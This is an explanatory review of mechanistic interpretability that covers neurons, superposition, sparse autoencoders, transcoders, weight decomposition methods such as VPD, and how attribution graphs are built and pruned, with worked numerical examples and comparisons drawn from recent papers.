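# Turning a neural network's learned connections into explanations people can use

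## Why a trained network's connections are hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes those numbers by hand. Engineers choose the network's overall shape and a training procedure, which then sets millions to trillions of connection strengths. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the result as a "dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Anyone who has the network's file can print every number in it, but it is hard to work out what the numbers do together.

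### Units, weights and layers

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron, which holds a single number. The network computes that number by multiplying the value of each earlier unit by a weight, adding up the results, and adding a constant called the bias. In many networks, it then replaces any negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. Suppose two earlier units hold 2 and 1, their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the bias is −0.2. The total is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the unit holds 0.5. If the second earlier unit held 4 instead, the total would be −0.4 and the unit would hold 0. One unit can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

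A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding later ones, and a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector. For a layer of 1,000 units, each input gives a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and about 0.7 if it was one half. The training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this a huge number of times. Because the loss depends only on the predictions, training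 doesn't favor weights that are easy to understand.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned code for that token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, then adds a mixture of information from the positions that scored highest. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights to get the activations of its neurons, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by another table to get a vector it can add back. Because each layer only adds, the final vector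 is the starting code plus a contribution from each head and each MLP, so a researcher can ask what each one contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this additive structure and the transformer's modular design among the properties that make the transformer especially open to analysis.

### A network whose weights made sense, in places

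The idea that people could read weights directly took its modern form in *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in the space of activations that stand for something in the input; that weights join features into circuits a person can read; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their best case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. When they laid out as a picture the weights into one of these neurons from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, they saw a curve of positive numbers surrounded by small negative or zero numbers. Detectors for the opposite orientation had inhibiting weights. The team then used this understanding to set new weights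 by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They also reported a long tail of smaller connections that their explanation left out, and many small weights whose role they did not know.

The same network held a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether some subtle resemblance connected these, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and it makes weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A researcher who sees a weight of, say, 0.4 cannot tell which of the 25 it represents.

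Individual neurons are especially hard to interpret in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An Alignment Forum essay, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an early large-scale labelling attempt in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Better explainers would raise that figure, but a neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of text has no short description.

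### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Olah and colleagues suggested that neurons mix features because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. They called this superposition. In InceptionV1, for example, a mid-level neuron detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car information is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The overlap causes little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

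Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to check completely. They trained a network to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept only the two most important, storing them in directions at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped.

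A triangle is one of the arrangements that appeared in these experiments, and its arithmetic fits on a page. Take three features, A, B and C, and two dimensions. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by multiplying each feature's arrow by that feature's strength and adding the results. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, so the reading for A is A's true strength minus half the sum of B's and C's. Researchers call the error from B and C "interference". A ReLU acts as the threshold by turning negative readings into zero.

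| True strengths (A, B, C) | Stored vector | Raw readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the threshold removes all the interference, and the reading is exact at any strength. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading. Two equally strong features both read at half their true value, and a weak feature next to a strong one reads as zero. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is the same as for an empty input.

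These failures differ in whether the lost strengths can be recovered. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle, with red, green and blue as the features. If at most two colours are present, the stored pair of numbers determines both strengths, so a better method than the simple threshold could recover them. This is no longer true when all three may be present. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point, so no method can tell them apart.

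Larger arrangements also contain arrows less than 90 degrees apart, so one feature adds a small positive amount to another's reading, which a threshold at zero lets through. Networks deal with this by learning a negative bias, which raises the threshold but also shrinks the true signals. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that in a layer of *d* dimensions holding *n* well-spread features, such a threshold can recover which features are active for almost every random combination, provided the number active stays well below *d*/log *n*. They also prove that for it to work on every combination, the number active can grow no faster than the square root of *d*. Constants aside, for 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100.

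Training can pack several features into the same dimension because this can give less error than leaving some of them out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each active with probability *p*, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Errors occur only when both are active, and the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing one feature properly and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing therefore gives less error whenever *p* is below one half, and fifty times less if each feature is active one time in a hundred. Most things a language model might need to represent (a particular chemist, a rule of Korean grammar) are far rarer than that.

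Superposition is well established in toy models but less so in large language models. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis there, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles and then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a case where training favors mixed neurons even when superposition is impossible. One neuron, which can only be on or off, helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If it fires only for the first token, the model must guess among the other three whenever it is off, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for either of two tokens, the model always guesses between two, and the loss is about 0.7. So a researcher who finds a neuron with several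 meanings doesn't yet know why it has them, and a method built to undo superposition may leave some of the mixing in place.

Where superposition occurs, it affects the weights as well as the activations, because overlapping features appear to have connections that play no part in how the network performs its task. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole.

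### What a simpler account has to do

The task is to replace a very large set of learned connections with a much smaller description. That description should be faithful to what the network computes, simple enough for a person to hold in mind, and useful to a particular person, such as an engineer looking for a fault or an auditor who must approve a release.

The basic check on faithfulness is ablation, in which a researcher removes a part of the network, or fixes it at a constant, and sees what changes. Many researchers fix a unit at its average, or at its value on some other input, rather than at zero, because setting a unit that is normally around 3 to 0 may put later layers in a state no real input produces. Removing the part tests whether the behaviour needs it, and removing everything else tests whether the part is enough. Barez and colleagues turn both results into scores. If a network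 gets 90% of answers right normally, 18% with the part removed and 63% with only the part left, the necessity of the part is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8 and its sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7. A part can have a low necessity score even if the network normally uses it, because networks often contain a second route to the same answer.

OpenAI researchers trained a small model on Python code and found the circuit it uses to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit records which mark opened the string, then copies it to the end. It uses five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons and a small piece of one attention layer. The circuit is sufficient, because it still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and necessary, because the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. But the researchers had forced most of the model's weights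 to zero during training. In ordinary networks, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The method draws a graph of which features affected which others, and even a short prompt can yield millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but it still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many to take in at once. To make a diagram that a reader can follow, the researchers grouped similar features, which left three main paths, one for each of the letters D, A and G. "National" has almost no influence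 in this diagram. The researchers suspect that the word matters mainly by changing which parts of the text the attention heads draw on, which the method does not explain. The diagram also covers only one prompt, so an engineer deciding whether to trust the model with acronyms in general might learn more from a cruder rule that held for thousands of names.

Attempts to make the connections easier to read follow a rough order. Researchers first choose which parts to describe. These may be neurons, features, trained stand-ins for whole layers (transcoders) or pieces split out of the weights (parameter decomposition). Researchers then trace how the parts affect one another and remove what matters little. Some train the network from the start to have fewer connections. They describe what is left in words or code, test the description against the original network, see how much shorter they can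 make it, and give it to someone who has a decision to make.

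## Choosing the parts: neurons, features or pieces of the weights

To draw a wiring diagram of a neural network, researchers first have to choose its units. They can use the network's own neurons and attention heads, train a second network that re-describes the activations as features, or split the weight matrices into simpler pieces. Ideally, each unit has one meaning, few units are active on any given input, and the network actually computes with them. For several years, features seemed to be the best choice. Work from 2026 suggests that neurons are better units than researchers had thought, and it has made pieces of the weights a serious third option.

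### Neurons and attention heads

Neurons take no work to find. The network itself computes their activations, so a diagram of neurons has no approximation error in its parts. The objection to using them is that so many are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers.

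The earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP's output vector, not the activations of its neurons. But the activation function, such as ReLU, acts on each neuron separately before the MLP's second table of weights mixes them, so training may tend to line features up with single neurons. Arora and colleagues compared activations with output entries on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones as a circuit, set the rest to their average values and measured how much of the preference remained. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. With a better estimate of influence, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder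 features, the usual alternative, were no smaller.

Agreement is an easy test, with template sentences and two possible answers. There is also some evidence from larger models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which short descriptions of neurons predicted when those neurons would activate strongly.

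The word "strongly" matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's highest activations are about as consistent in meaning as those of a learned feature, while its weaker activations are noticeably more mixed. The sign matters as well. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they studied, a neuron's activation is a product:

activation = σ(*g*) × *u*

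Here *g* and *u* are the dot products of the input with two learned vectors, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because *u* can be positive or negative, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the input directions that produce the two cases are roughly perpendicular. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign, and keep only the 50 or so strongest units for each token. Treating both signs as one unit may cause a fair amount of apparent polysemanticity.

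Like neurons, attention heads are already part of the model and describe its computation exactly, but they are much coarser. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and only 234 larger components, meaning heads and whole MLP layers. With so few heads, some probably perform more than one function.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses an activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. In its basic form it has two steps:

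*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

reconstruction of *x* = *D f* + *b*

The vector *x* comes from the model, for example the residual stream after some layer. The encoder *E* produces the feature activations *f*, the decoder *D* holds one direction for each feature, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of *f*, which pushes most activations to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations. For three features stored as arrows in two dimensions, an ideal SAE would turn two numbers into three activations, usually with only one above zero.

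SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and the part they miss (the error term) has no interpretation, though the model may depend on it. A large SAE may also split one feature into several narrow ones. Another possible defect is absorption, where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one already covers the case. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might not fire on "lion" because there is already a lion feature. Even if few features are active on each token, the total across tokens and layers can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs with about 100 active features per token at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found that between 10,700 and 31,100 feature activations differed between a single sentence and its altered version.

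An SAE is still a sensible choice for someone who wants to know what information is present at one point in a model and doesn't already have specific concepts to look for. If they do, and have labelled examples of them, an SAE may add little. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression across 113 classification tasks. An SAE also describes a vector the model has already computed, without showing how a layer produced it.

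### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its features replace the MLP's neurons, so a researcher can trace information into and out of a feature.

The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built goes one step further. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, and a separate transcoder at each layer gives a long chain of near-identical features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Write *x*(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, *y*(ℓ) for the output of the original MLP there, and *a*(ℓ) for the feature activations. The encoder is

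*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

where JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone. The reconstructed MLP output adds up contributions from the features of every layer so far:

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

Each feature thus has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The 18-layer model in the experiment has 17 MLPs, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 153 decoder matrices where separate transcoders would need 17. Training lowers the sum of two losses:

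reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(*c* × ‖*D*ᵢ‖ × *a*ᵢ)

The researchers choose the constants λ and *c*, and ‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the combined length of feature *i*'s decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Inputs of 0.1, 1 and 3 give about 0.1, 0.76 and 0.995, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features. Without the decoder length in the formula, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

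The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model swaps every MLP for its reconstruction and runs attention as usual. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy tokens. The set included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Errors also build up, because each encoder after the first reads a stream that earlier reconstructions have changed. Results vary a lot with the setting. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched its top token 98.7% of the time, but the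 prompts all came from one narrow family of tasks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested an image model and found that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders performed about equally. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced late layers and got worse when they replaced every layer.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and add back the reconstruction error at each layer, so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They can then draw an attribution graph, but because the corrections guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the mechanism is right. A better check is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with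 a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). The differences then compounded over the following layers.

The cross-layer shortcut can hide a mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version folds into features at layer 1, making the graph much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the simpler graph misrepresents how it reaches its answer.

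### Do the features belong to the network?

Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with raw neurons, after setting weakly active neurons to zero, and the neurons did much worse on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should give neurons the same gradient-based tracing as transcoder features, because selecting neurons by activation alone puts them at a disadvantage.

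Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the poor result on Gemma 3 4B, then largely fixed it by training one extra matrix to adjust the pruned MLP's output. With this matrix, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence (how much two sets of probabilities differ). The neurons still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to make no difference to the model's predictions.

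They then examined individual features in 13 public transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion weights. Many features closely matched a single neuron, with an encoder and a decoder that pointed in nearly the same directions as that neuron's input and output weights. These "neuron features" were a minority of the features but produced over half of all feature activations in late layers. That share rose from 58% in the smallest Gemma model to 83% in the largest. Early layers had few neuron features.

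Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points and counted the features that came back. With a million features available, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when each sign is counted separately. They also compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. The alignment between the two was about 0.3 with all features, about the same with neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features. In one training setup, many of these remaining features had stayed near their random starting directions. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead made training reach the same loss faster and raised the share of features close to a neuron from 11% to 92%. Two transcoders can thus be equally accurate and contain very different features, which makes it harder to treat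 the features as facts about the model.

Transcoders can still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons activate in one layer, and none in that layer is dedicated to red. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time into features that do mean red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. They also report early evidence against the cross-layer design. In two small cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were least like any neuron.

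### Splitting the weights into pieces

The other approach is to decompose the weights and leave the activations as they are. The simplest useful matrix has rank one. It takes the dot product of its input with a fixed vector *V* and multiplies another fixed vector *U* by the result. If *V* = (1, 2) and *U* = (3, 0, 1), the input (2, 1) has a dot product of 4 with *V*, so the output is (12, 0, 4). Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and the problem is to find a sum that reflects how the network uses the matrix.

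The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), split a network into components that were each as large as the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the memory. Researchers also had to guess beforehand how many components would be active on each input, and APD estimated the components' importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains how these problems made APD impractical and introduces SPD, which uses rank-one pieces and tests them by random ablation. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

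Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the approach work on a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the pieces to add up to the original weights. As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input, and those that matter should give the right output whichever of the others are also present. Each piece should also contain as little machinery as possible.

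The first step is to write each weight matrix as

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. A penalty keeps Δ small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because the network may hold more mechanisms than dimensions. This makes the description longer on paper. One of the matrices in the experiment is 768 by 3,072, and VPD gives it 3,072 pieces of 3,840 numbers each, five times as many numbers as the matrix itself. The simplification comes only from needing few pieces at a time.

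Next, VPD estimates which pieces matter at each position in a text. A helper network takes the model's activations as input and gives every piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the piece has to stay. Judging by its listed dimensions, the helper has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

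VPD then checks these estimates by ablation. It multiplies each piece by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

with *r* anywhere between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, and a piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength at all. The masked model should still predict what the original predicts, and the KL divergence between them is the error that training lowers.

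Testing every combination is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose piece A adds 3 to some number and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant in a simple ablation. Removing either one alone shifts the result by 3, so both count as important under VPD's rule.

There are too many combinations to run them all, so VPD samples some values of *r* at random and uses an optimiser, called the adversary, to set the others. The adversary repeatedly moves *r* in whatever direction increases the error most. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary because a decomposition could pass the random tests and still give a masked model that did worse than chance for some values of *r*.

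Two penalties complete the method. One adds up the importances, which pushes most of them to zero. The other charges a little extra for pieces that matter often. Apart from a constant, a piece that matters at *n* positions costs *n* × log₂(1 + *n*). One piece that matters at 1,000 positions costs about 9,970, while two that each matter at 500 cost about 8,970 together, so training has a reason to separate two unrelated jobs that happen to share a piece. The full loss is

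0.5 × adversarial error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance penalty + 0.0001 × frequency penalty + 10⁷ × mean squared size of Δ

The separation doesn't always work. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces still did two unrelated jobs, one when the dot product with *V* was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, much like the two-sided neurons in Gemma.

### What VPD found in a 67-million-parameter model

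Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a large collection of English text and code, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. At the end, 9,972 of these were in use. On average, 205 of them, about 2%, mattered at any one token position.

The attention results are the most distinctive, since transcoders replace only MLPs. A head scores relevance by multiplying the current position's vector by a query matrix and earlier positions' vectors by a key matrix, then taking dot products. One head in the model put most of its attention on the preceding token, so someone studying heads one at a time would label it a "previous token head". But other heads did some of the same work. VPD found one query piece and one key piece, both important at over 96% of positions, that spanned all the heads in the layer. Removing their interaction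 destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. Other pieces had narrower roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but".

Pretraining compute recovered is one measure of how much of the model the pieces capture. It is the fraction of the original training run that the model needed to become as good as its decomposed version.

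| Pieces in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The first drop is small because the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, so it is little evidence that they are the right pieces. The rows with masks are the real test of that, and there the decomposition recovers only 8 to 27%. This measure is harsh because the last part of a training run uses a lot of compute for small gains. The loss in the worst row means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 27% lower than before. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a 16-million-feature SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 recovered about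 10%, although the two models may not be comparable on this measure.

The adversarial results worry me less for their starting point than for how fast they deteriorate.

With 20 steps of optimisation, the adversary could raise the KL divergence between the original and altered models to 0.83. The divergence reached 3.8 at 80 steps, 25 at 160 and 40 at 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8. So partly removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces makes the model far worse than guessing uniformly at random.

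But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each add a stray 0.01 or −0.01 to the same number. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3 or −0.3. An adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves about 5. No researcher would choose that combination by accident, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to reject a decomposition because of it. Their evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same *r* for every text in a batch, so that it's harder to exploit noise in any single text. The figures above already include this restriction. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that substantially more is achievable.

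### Feature splitting

A transcoder with more features usually gives a more accurate reconstruction with fewer active features, but it may do so by feature splitting, which replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for legal language might become separate features for contracts, court rulings and statutes. At the extreme, a transcoder with one feature for every training example would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but it would be a lookup table that explained nothing about the model.

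VPD's masks make this difficult. If VPD split one mechanism into ten near-copies, each able to do the whole job, and marked only one as important on each input, the masks could turn on the other nine at the same time. The output would then be ten times too large. The leftover Δ can't reliably cancel the excess, because the masks may switch Δ off.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces. The number of live pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count includes only pieces active at least once per million tokens, so it differs from the 9,972 above.) Accuracy and sparsity also hardly changed, so the extra capacity went unused. By contrast, the number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity.

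They also looked for split features directly, by matching the output directions of small and large decompositions. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest runs. The VPD result is weaker evidence against splitting than the flat count, because VPD's pieces have low similarity across runs in general, and a piece with no match can't have two.

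### VPD and transcoders on equal terms

In their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. At any given level of sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD than with ordinary or cross-layer transcoders, under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. The best transcoders, with 16 active features per layer, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

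These transcoders were fragile, though. They had trained with each encoder reading the original model's residual stream, and the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when the encoders instead read a stream containing the errors of earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on the altered stream failed when they read the original one. They had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors rather than learning what each MLP does. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

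Transcoders trained in the usual way are more consistent between training runs than VPD. The output directions of VPD's pieces had an average best-match similarity of 0.48 from one run to another, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoder features and about 0.13 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Even if they are right, someone reading one decomposition can't be sure which of its parts would reappear in another run.

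### When to use which

Neurons are a reasonable default for tracing one behaviour through the MLPs of a large model, because they require no training or approximation. Transcoders are more useful for early layers and for very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself. The figure for neurons was close to zero, though it rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more neurons and uses only some of them on each token. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they replace, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

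A cross-layer transcoder suits someone who wants short, readable graphs for many prompts, has the compute to train it, and will check the important steps against the original model. VPD is the natural choice for studying attention that spans several heads, or for someone who intends to change the weights. Its pieces are parts of the weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues have used them to edit a model by hand. However, that model has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

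None of these units alone makes a circuit short enough to read. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed Arora and colleagues' threshold for influence, and the researchers picked out 23 of them by hand to make a diagram a person could follow.

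## Tracing the connections and cutting them down

Once researchers have chosen the parts, they have to work out which ones affected which. A common method is the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave the method this form in 2025, and several groups have since rebuilt it. In a joint review with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath counted more than 7,000 graphs that people had made on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools.

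### From a prompt to a graph

The graph describes the corrected replacement model, including its error terms and frozen attention patterns and normalisation. An attention head with a fixed pattern only multiplies the vector at one position by a table of weights and copies a set share of the result to another position. Normalisation, which rescales a vector according to its size, becomes division by a constant. Both steps are then linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. The only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds.

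The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the candidates for the next token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the candidates to the smallest set that covers 95% of the model's probability, with a maximum of ten.

The connection, or edge, from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the strength

edge(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*)

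where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w* is an effective weight. To find *w*, take the vector that the source writes into the residual stream, carry it along every fixed route to the target's layer and position, and take the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector. Some routes stay in the stream and others pass through attention heads. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so its contributions from all of them are added together.

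Suppose a target feature has three inputs. One source has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5, so its edge is 2. Another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, so its edge is −0.6. An error node contributes an edge of 0.3. The edges add up to 1.7, which is the target's total input before its threshold is applied. The edges therefore account for all of a feature's input, but some of it may come from error nodes, which can't be traced further because they have no incoming edges.

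A single backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients during training) finds all the edges into one target. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can start from the predicted token and work backwards through only the most influential nodes.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is to rank the nodes by their influence on the predicted token, including influence through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its edges, and a node's total influence is the sum over all its paths. If *A* is the table of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

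*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose a predicted token gets 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y. X gets 70% of its input from the word "Digital" and 30% from an error node, while Y gets all of its input from "Digital". The influence of "Digital" on the predicted token is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

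By default, the procedure keeps the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This cuts the number of nodes tenfold and usually cuts the number of edges about 500-fold.

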